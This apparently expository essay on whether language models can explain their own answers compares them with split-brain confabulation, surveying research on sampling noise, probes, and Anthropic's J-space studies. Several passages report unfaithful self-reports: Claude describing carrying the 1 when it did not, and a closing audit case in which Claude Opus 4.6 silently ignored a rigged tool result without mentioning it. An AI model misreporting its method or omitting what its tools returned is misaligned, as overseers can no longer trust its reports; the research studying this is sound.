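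Neither the layers nor the key-value cache store the noise. The text shows only that Porto won, so one can infer that the gap in the noise was more than 0.20, but not by how much. Even a saved copy of the noise would contain no information about the merits of either city.

The patient's right hemisphere held the snow scene, and an intact corpus callosum would have passed it to the left. But no part of the transformer ever held the reason Porto won, so an extra internal connection would not give the model access to it. Sampling therefore meets the first condition for a counterpart to the split brain, that the information has no internal route to the explanation, but not the second, that some part of the system holds the information. If the model still explains why Porto was the better choice, it resembles the interpreter.

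### How improbable the token was

A model can still estimate how unlikely the chosen token was. Once "Porto" is part of the text, later layers can compare it with what the model had been about to predict, even though the final probabilities are not in the cache. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a signal in Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped the model's internal states at layer 21 by how surprising the latest token had been, and the group averages lay along a curve. Steering the states towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering them towards the low-surprise end lowered it. The signal therefore affects the model's output, although the researchers do not know how.

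They also appended tokens of different probabilities to the same text. The relative change in entropy depended roughly linearly on the token's excess surprise, (*S* − *H*) / *H*, where *S* is the token's surprise and *H* is the entropy before it. For Porto, the excess is 16 percent, and for Lisbon it would have been −13 percent. Later layers could use such a signal to detect that the less likely city had come up, but not why. The researchers separately tested the model's explicit reports that someone else began its answer, and the signal appears to play no part in them.

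At most tokens, the random draw matters much less than it does in the choice between Lisbon and Porto. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model processes its own text. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat output, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. A model would have an entropy of 0.02 nats if, for example, it gave one token a probability of about 99.7 percent and another the rest, so the draw would almost always pick the first.

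The comparison with web text overstates the effect of a model's own writing, because the chat format also lowers entropy. In a more closely matched test, five models processed one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. For models with about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. There was essentially no difference for models with about 2 billion parameters, or for a version of Llama that had not been trained as an assistant. All of these models are well behind today's best, so 0.02 nats may not be typical now.

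Assistant training also reduces the role of chance in larger choices. When given prompts such as "Think of a food" 50 times each, the assistant version of Llama chose the same topic far more often than the version without this training. If a model picks the same food nearly every time, it makes sense to look for the reason in its internal states.

### Inferring the temperature

The temperature also influences the answer from outside the network, and no layer receives it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, found that Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature when asked. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW", while at a high temperature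 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the sampling temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the model's report. They offer it as an illustration and did not measure how often the model was right. The evidence was in the text, so another reader could have used it just as well.

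*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that, by this standard, someone who reads their own temperature off a thermometer is introspecting. Song and colleagues think introspection requires privileged access, which means a system can find out about its own states more reliably than an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, plain or "crazy" sentences, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Even when only clearly low and clearly high temperatures were compared, the models' reports were no more accurate than chance. The models also judged their own settings no better than other models did.

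That is good evidence against these models, all from 2025 or earlier, but each had only a short text to judge from. A longer answer might give a model better evidence. At temperature 1, the average surprisal of the tokens the program picks equals the model's entropy, which is 0.96 nats for the customer-service agent's four options. The average would be only 0.62 nats at temperature 0.5 and 1.34 at temperature 2, both measured against the temperature-1 probabilities.

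Asvin G. and Lindsey found that even the untrained version of Llama became more certain over the course of a low-temperature text and less certain over a high-temperature one. A model's states may therefore hold evidence about the temperature that someone with only the text lacks. Song and colleagues' results give no sign that the models they tested used such evidence in their reports.

### Single tokens that redirect an answer

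A long answer can depend on one uncertain token even if hundreds of others are nearly certain. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues call such a token a forking token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). To find forking tokens in GPT-3.5's output, they went through an answer position by position, tried each alternative token to which the model had given at least 5 percent probability, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each alternative. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

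One question was to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the model's most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then, in the first step of its reasoning, the model wrote "Mia", as in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the model had just written an equation that comes to 8.9, the right answer. It then gave a 54 percent probability to "9", which led to the wrong answer, 9.8, and 29 percent to "8".

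Some forks look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model that wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers lowered the scores of common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The program took the highest-scoring token in both runs, so the example shows a fork but not random sampling. If a user asked why the host was missing, the model's answer would probably not mention the comma.

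How common forks are depends on the task. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43 percent of answers to exam questions and in none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle. They analysed only about 30 questions per task, on one model that is now old. High entropy alone is not enough to identify a fork because, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out, it also picks out harmless choices such as "company" or "company's". To find out whether a choice matters, researchers have to continue the text from both options.

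If the program is sampling, chance may decide between "Mia" and "Robin", and the chosen name then becomes part of the text. The model can later explain, correctly, that it answered "Mia Sara" because it had identified her as the actress. This explanation traces the answer back to the point where the name was sampled, but it cannot explain why "Mia" was drawn. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might. If so, the model builds on the accident, much as the interpreter built a story around what the left hand had done.

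### Replaying the same noise

Researchers can save the sampling noise and reuse it after changing something else to see whether the answer changes. In the example, Porto's noise exceeded Lisbon's by 0.70. Without the mention of port wine, Porto's probability would have been 0.30, and Lisbon's lead in log-probability would have been ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. That lead is larger than 0.70, so the model would have answered Lisbon. On this occasion, the mention of port wine changed the answer. If removing it had lowered Porto's probability only to 0.40, Lisbon's lead would have been 0.41 and the model would still have answered Porto.

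If nobody saved the noise, we can calculate only the probability of what would have happened. Porto would have been chosen 45 times in 100 with the port wine and 30 times without it. Since it was chosen with the port wine, the chance that it would have been chosen anyway is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that does this for whole texts by drawing noise consistent with the tokens that appeared. The result assumes that the program samples by the Gumbel method. When there are more than two options, another sampling method with the same probabilities could give a different answer.

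They used it to test a weight edit meant to make an older model, GPT2-XL, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and replayed the inferred noise through the edited model. The edited model placed the Louvre in Rome in 54.6 percent of the new sentences and left it in Paris in the rest. Other parts of the sentences changed too, and because the noise was the same, those changes came from the edit rather than from new random draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a similar replay to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score but stay otherwise close to the original.

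### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so it should choose Lisbon every time. Yet commercial services give varying answers at this setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot control, so the same request can produce slightly different scores.

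Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When its engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The shifts are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, across batch sizes, the top token's probability typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit number format, and by less than 0.1 points in the more precise FP16. Neither shift would change which token ranks first when the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent, but the larger one could when they are 50.1 and 49.9. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that such shifts may also matter above temperature zero. If Lisbon's stretch of the line ends at 0.55 and the random number is 0.549, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the output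 from Lisbon to Porto.

Unlike sampling noise, rounding errors arise inside the network, and later positions can attend to most of the states they alter. But a slightly altered state contains no record that other people's requests altered it, so the model could not report that it produced "Porto" because the server was busy.

### Measuring how much was chance

Running the same prompt many times is the simplest way to find out how much chance contributed to an answer. If Porto comes up in 45 of 100 runs, its probability is about 45 percent, give or take 5 points, and an explanation that makes Porto sound inevitable is wrong. If it comes up in 99, chance had little to do with it. Hydari and Iqbal add that anything else the system uses, such as a web page or a database, has to stay the same from run to run.

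When prompts differ as well, researchers can divide the variation in the answers into two parts. If *p* is the probability of Porto for a given prompt, then

total variance = the average of *p*(1 − *p*) + the variance of *p* across prompts

The first part is due to chance, and the second to differences between the prompts. Suppose *p* is 0.45 for the half of users who mention port wine and 0.30 for the rest. The first part is then 0.229 and the second 0.006, so chance accounts for about 98 percent of the variation, even though mentioning port wine makes Porto 1.5 times as likely. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, chance would account for only 19 percent.

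The model also samples its explanation, so one false explanation may be an unlucky draw. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise tests of models' explanations for overlooking this and advise against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Researchers can keep the answer fixed and have the model explain it 100 times. If the model cites the port wine in half of the explanations and the beaches in the other half, chance largely determines which reason a user sees.

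## Information that can be decoded but is not used

A model's internal state can hold information that plays no part in its answer. This is the reverse of a random draw, which influences the answer without leaving a record in any internal state. As with the memorised route to "Austin", a probe may find information that the model never needed. People often describe such findings as a model knowing something it doesn't say, which makes the model sound like the patient's silent right hemisphere. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the information does inside the model.

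### What a probe's success shows

To train a probe for "Texas", researchers run the model on many questions about cities and save the residual stream *h* at one layer and position each time. They label each vector "Texas" or "not Texas" and fit a classifier:

probability of "Texas" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the vector *w* and the number *b* to match the labels, but does not change the model's own weights. The researchers then test the probe on questions not used in training. If the probe does well, *h* contains information about the state in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But *w* is not part of the model, and the model's later layers might not compute anything like that sum.

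The probe may do the computing itself. If *h* contains only "Dallas" and the training questions cover enough Texan cities, the probe can learn which cities are in Texas. Its success would then not be evidence that the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) used several controls against this in *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave eight open language models engineering sketches written as lists of shapes and coordinates. One set of probes tested for the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. Another tested whether the whole sketch had too few, too many or the right number of constraints. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and averages over the categories. A perfect score is 1.

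| What the classifier received | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| States of the trained models, linear probe | 0.68–0.72 | 0.72–0.74 |
| States of the same models with random weights, linear probe | 0.48–0.55 | 0.68–0.69 |
| The sketch's raw numbers, linear classifier | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| The sketch's raw numbers, decision trees | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |

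They also shuffled the labels, a control that dates back to 2019 work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Probes for the relations scored only about 0.12 with shuffled labels, so the real probes did not succeed just because they were flexible enough to fit any labels.

The objection is largely right about the status of the whole sketch, because probes did almost as well on the states of a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. For the relations, probes scored about 0.2 higher on the trained models' states. The decision trees could also recover the relation from the raw numbers, but the trained models had put it into a form that a linear probe could extract.

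### Taking the information away

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove or replace it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this into a method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and applied it to BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. Later studies take the distinction between encoded and used information from this paper.

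They first trained a linear probe for some property of a word, such as its part of speech, on the final layer's vectors. They then deleted the directions the probe relied on. For a single direction *w* of length one, that means replacing *h* with

*h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the stripped vectors. Deleting any directions may make predictions worse, so they compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

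| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently used the part of speech. The probe could also tell fairly well whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information did no harm. The last row is the weakest evidence, even though it shows the largest effect, because the method deleted 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

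A null result like this applies only to the part of the network and the task tested. When Elazar and colleagues instead hid the word to be predicted and deleted information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, its predictions did get somewhat worse. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a deleted one. Unchanged behaviour after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the information.

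A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it hardly uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B. When they told the model to answer deceptively, deleting the probe's whole direction flipped its True or False answer on 18.1 percent of statements. They then split the model's vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of parts. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe, then by how strongly a small change in each would shift the answer. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

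Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two rates were 12.2 and 8.5 percent, so the two kinds of feature probably differ less than the original figures suggest.

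Probes can also miss information that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They took the middle-layer state of one shape from an image with two shapes and patched it into the same place in an image with only that shape. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although the patch had not added a shape. Yet probes did poorly at recovering the count from those states. In the last layers, probes on the shapes' positions recovered the count more than 90 percent of the time, but patching those positions did not change the model's answer. This is at least partly because the model takes its answer from a separate summary position, so information in the other positions cannot affect the answer after the last attention step.

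### The right word in the state, the wrong word in the answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a model's error about something it could have read off its own prompt. In the main test, the prompt sets `KEY1 = [apple]` and, 256 filler tokens later, `KEY2 = [banana]`. After more filler, the model must give the value of KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" a dozen times as a distraction, and there are about 50 candidate words.

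Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, was right 20 percent of the time. When it chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final-layer state identified the right one 73.9 percent of the time, compared with a chance rate of 2 percent. That was the best result of four conditions. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39.0 percent. In a harder task, where the prompt kept reassigning one key and asked for its first value, the corresponding figures were 35.4 and 12.4 percent.

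Karim and colleagues report no shuffled-label control, but the probe was probably not solving the task by itself. They tested it on trials it had not trained on, and the same kind of probe scored only 8.3 percent on a middle layer.

It is less clear that the model failed to use the value. A model scores its next token by taking weighted sums of the final-layer vector, much as a probe does, so the probe is like a second output step trained specifically for this task. "Apple" may have raised its own score and still lost to "banana". In another run under the same conditions, the right word trailed the best wrong one by an average of 1.02 points, counting both right and wrong trials. A gap of that size makes the wrong word about 2.8 times as likely, which is closer than one would expect if the model had not used the right one. The researchers' patching tests also suggest that the value was used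 but outweighed, since some late attention layers pushed the output towards the right word and late feed-forward networks often pushed against it.

When the researchers restated the right value every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, even with 1,024 tokens of filler. The model could do the task, although restating the value also made it easier by putting the answer close to the question.

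Liang and colleagues found a similar gap in their sketches. On the same pairs of shapes, probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8 percent of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38. But the comparison favours the probes, which had thousands of labelled examples while the models had none. After fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models reached 0.64 to 0.70, though the fine-tuning may have changed the information in their states as well as their use of it. The study's patching experiments don't show whether the models' answers depend on that information, because they measured only the effect on the probe's output.

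### A fact that arrives too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) explains in more detail why a model might fail to use a fact it has already retrieved. Its example is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Completing it takes two steps, from "Imagine" to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers tested six open models, all old by now, and focused on questions where a model got each step right separately but got the combination wrong.

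To read the internal states, the researchers copied a vector from the question into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe whatever is at that position. If the model named John Lennon, they counted the fact as present. This partly avoids the objection about probes, because no classifier could have learned the answers. However, the model's layers process the vector further, so they may sometimes finish a step that was incomplete when the vector was copied.

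The process usually ran as follows:

1. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" came to contain John Lennon. The researchers found him there in 41 to 78 percent of cases.
2. In the middle layers, attention carried information about him to the last word, "is".
3. In the later layers, the state at "is" came to contain Yoko Ono.

Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that one layer can supply may not be available from another. Suppose layers 8 to 15 can get from John Lennon to his wife, but his name reaches "is" only at layer 18. Information moves only to higher layers, so the layers that could have completed the second step have already run. Consistent with this, in four of the six models the intermediate entity (here, John Lennon) appeared at a later layer on average when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the average was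 11.9 for wrong answers and 8.9 for correct ones. In the other two models, the entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers, so lateness can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers tested the idea by back-patching. They ran a question once and saved the vector at one position from a later layer. Then they reran the question with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. In the example, this means layers 8 to 15 run again on a vector that already represents John Lennon. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers.

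Those figures are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some repairs may be luck. But back-patching is better evidence than a probe, because the model itself produced the right answer from a state it had computed while producing the wrong one.

The model has no route that carries John Lennon to the second step of the answer, which is different from having a route and failing to use it. But when the model later explains its answer, it could still read John Lennon from the cache at the higher layers, and so mention a fact that it had been unable to use in the answer.

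### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't produce

Sometimes a model never writes an answer that it can recognise. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score ÷ all pairs

The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. They compared each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. In three pairs, the model was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one. When the researchers instead asked it whether each answer was true, it gave "True" a higher probability for the right answer in five pairs. A linear probe on the model's internal states scored the right answer higher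 in all eight, yet the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Across three small models and about 1,700 questions, *K* was on average 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers trained the probe on other questions that excluded the test facts, so the probe could not simply have learned the answers.

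Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but it was hidden in the weights, not in the state that produced the wrong answer. The probe's input was a state the model computed after the researchers added "Volvo Buses" to the text. That state did not exist while the model was writing "BMW", so neither that answer nor an explanation of it could have drawn on the state. The closest human case is someone who can't recall a name but picks it out of a list, which people with intact brains often do.

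### An unused state and the silent hemisphere

The internal states of models that process images can contain much more information than an answer needs. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked three such models one-word questions about pictures, for example whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could recover almost everything in the scene from the internal states with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of the other objects. The study did not test whether the models used these details, and they mostly had no reason to when answering a question about a blue sphere. But the scores for words other than "yes" and "no" carried traces of the sphere's size and material. Even information that seems irrelevant to an answer may therefore slightly shift the probabilities of words that the model doesn't write.

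A state that only a probe can detect is a poor match for the right hemisphere because it fails the second condition for a counterpart to the split brain, that the part holding the information can act on it. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could tell that the snow scene had reached the right hemisphere because the patient's left hand pointed at the shovel. His explanation was false because it left out the scene, which had made his hand point there. If phrase boundaries have no effect on BERT's choice of a word, an explanation of that choice need not mention them.

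Unused information is also common in undivided brains. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, although only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

A different risk is that a model's explanation will draw on a state that its answer didn't use. Suppose a model completes the sentence about "Imagine" with "Yoko Ono" because it directly associates the song with her name. Its states may also contain John Lennon. If a user asks why, the model could read Lennon from the cache and explain that he performed the song and was married to her. The explanation would draw on a real internal state but be wrong about how the model got its answer. Biran and colleagues excluded cases like this by also giving the models the shortened sentence "The spouse of Imagine is". They dropped the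 question if a model still answered "Yoko Ono", because it could do so without any mention of a performer.

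## Information that drives an answer but is not reported

A language model would most closely resemble a split-brain patient if it produced an answer by one process and described a different one when explaining it. Researchers found an example of this in how a model adds two numbers. A later study of Claude suggests that such mismatches occur because most of the information in a model's states may not be in a form that the model can readily put into words.

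### Adding 36 and 59

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the 2025 Anthropic paper that traced "Texas" on the way to "Austin", also describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two sets of features worked on the sum in parallel. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to get a total near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answered "95", which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

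When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method children learn at school. The part about the ones is roughly right, since the model did use the last digits. But according to the researchers, it didn't carry the 1 and got the tens from its estimate of the sum.

There is also evidence that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The feature became active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. Because of the journal's numbering, this also meant adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

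The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying the 1. It learns to do arithmetic because training adjusts its weights until the answers come out right, by whatever method works. Neither process requires the explanation to match the method the model uses.

This looks like a functional disconnection. The features led to the answer, and later positions could read most of them from the cache. But the researchers traced only how the model produced "95", not how it produced the explanation, so they did not show that the explanation ignored those features. The model may also have treated the question as a request for a worked solution, and carrying the 1 is a good answer to that request.

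Dehaene and Naccache mention the finding alongside Gazzaniga's patients and the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. They suspect Claude has a similar gap between how it acts and how it describes its actions, but add that this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

### Finding states that a model is ready to put into words

If some internal states are easier to report than others, researchers need a way to tell them apart. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens. It was used to find the J-space, the set of representations that Claude is ready to put into words.

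The lens measures how a small change to a state at one layer would change what the model goes on to write. Let *h*(*l*, *i*) be the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, as before, and let *L* be the last layer. For each layer, the researchers calculated

*J*(*l*) = the average of ∂*h*(*L*, *j*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *i*) over many texts, all positions *i* and all positions *j* from *i* onwards.

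The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes per small change in each number in the earlier state. The method reads a state by multiplying it by *J*(*l*) and passing the result through the model's own output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the state tends to make the model write, now or later.

A state might make a word more likely because of something peculiar to one text. Averaging over 1,000 texts leaves the words that the state promotes across many contexts. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though that word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer.

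Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. There are more of these tokens than numbers in the stream, so enough lens vectors could be combined to rebuild almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted only the vectors that were clearly active, usually about 25 at a time in the middle layers. They subtracted the variance that the same number of random directions would explain, and found that the lens vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's states. Much of the rest appears to concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line.

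### How often the swaps worked

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly a state pointed along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model answered "6" instead of "8".

They also checked whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the state that carry the same concept. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In the first test below, the model picked an item from a category such as sports and named it. In the second, it answered questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact, such as the spider. In the third, they made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts about different facts.

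| Test and criterion | What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: the new item reaches the top five | Lens vectors | 88% |
| | The concept's part inside the J-space | 59% |
| | The remainder | 5% |
| Two-step questions: the new answer comes first | Lens vectors, Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| | Lens vectors, Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| | Lens vectors, Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| A second set of 90 two-step questions: the new answer comes first | Lens vectors | 60% |
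| | The intermediate fact's part inside the J-space | 61% |
| | The remainder | 28% |
| | The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |
| One concept in different prompts: the new answer comes first | Lens vectors | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| | Lens vectors at double strength | 101 of 192 (53%) |

In the naming test, the part of a typical concept vector inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. The rest of the vector had some effect on the two-step questions, but nearly all of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

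Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses. The first explanation would help explain why a model describes addition so badly.

### Writing Spanish and calling it French

One experiment separates what a model does from what it reports. Researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and gave it different tasks that depended on the language. In each task, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens.

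After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language of the Spanish passage. Its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and the answers based on them on essentially every trial, and it had almost no effect on the other two tasks.

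The model evidently relies on at least partly different states to continue the passage and to name its language. The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could have copied its language when continuing it. But the same passage was present when the model had to name the language, and it still answered "French."

In this respect, the model resembles the patient. One representation guided the writing and another supplied the report, and changing the second did not alter the first. However, the researchers created the mismatch with the swap. Without it, the model wrote Spanish and called it Spanish. They also ran the tasks separately, so the model never had to explain why it was writing a language it called French. The addition example is weaker as an experiment, but its mismatch arose without anyone editing the model's states.

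In a test with line lengths, the gap depended on the task. Claude can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same column, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. While Claude continued the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages.

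The line length therefore meets the second condition for a counterpart to the split brain, because the model can act on it. It fails the first because the line length can reach the model's report, and does when the task calls for the number. By contrast, asking the patient about the snow scene did not bring the scene into his left hemisphere.

Gurnee and colleagues instead compare their finding to blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess better than chance where something is. Blindsight is an example of information guiding behaviour without being reported, and the comparison does not require two hemispheres. But a person with blindsight cannot bring the missing sight into awareness on request either.

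It is less clear that a model can retrieve such information after it has acted. In another test, the researchers put the question before the passage. When Claude had to name the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" appeared in the J-space as it processed the passage. When it only had to predict the word, "adjective" did not appear, although the word it predicted was an adjective. A question that comes after an answer cannot change the earlier states, so a model asked "How did you get that?" has to extract its method from them, and they may hold the method in a form that is harder to report.

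### Limits and outside reviews

A model might be able to report a concept even if it is missing from the lens's list of words. The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The list doesn't show how the words relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists. The lens also finds little in roughly the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is little to find or because the method fails there.

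Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, or say how information gets into it. They call the tasks that bypass it "automatic", but suggest that the word could also be defined as bypassing the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments found. The results for particular tasks, such as continuing a Spanish passage, do not depend on how "automatic" is defined.

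Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. These four think there is strong evidence that some representations are especially easy for a model to report and reason with, but they are less convinced that these representations form a single system. Different representations might become reportable through different mechanisms, in which case a model would have no single boundary between what it can report and what it cannot.

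Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also accepts the central finding. He and two junior researchers tried to reproduce it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model named. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind had moderate success in bringing that concept into the J-space, and tests with words in different languages worked. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

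For two-step questions, swapping in the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so those results do not show that Qwen used that fact. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The replication he describes does not include the Spanish passages or the line lengths, so the clearest evidence for a split between acting and reporting still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

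### A tool result that the model ignored

A model can also leave out the source of an answer when nobody has altered its states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) includes a case in which a model misreported a tool result. Anthropic first investigated the case while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, the model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

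The researchers read the model's state at that point with a natural language autoencoder, the pair of networks that describes a vector in words and then rebuilds it from the description. According to the description, the model had already worked out the answer and was using it instead of the tool's. They also traced which internal features had contributed to the output, and the results supported the description.

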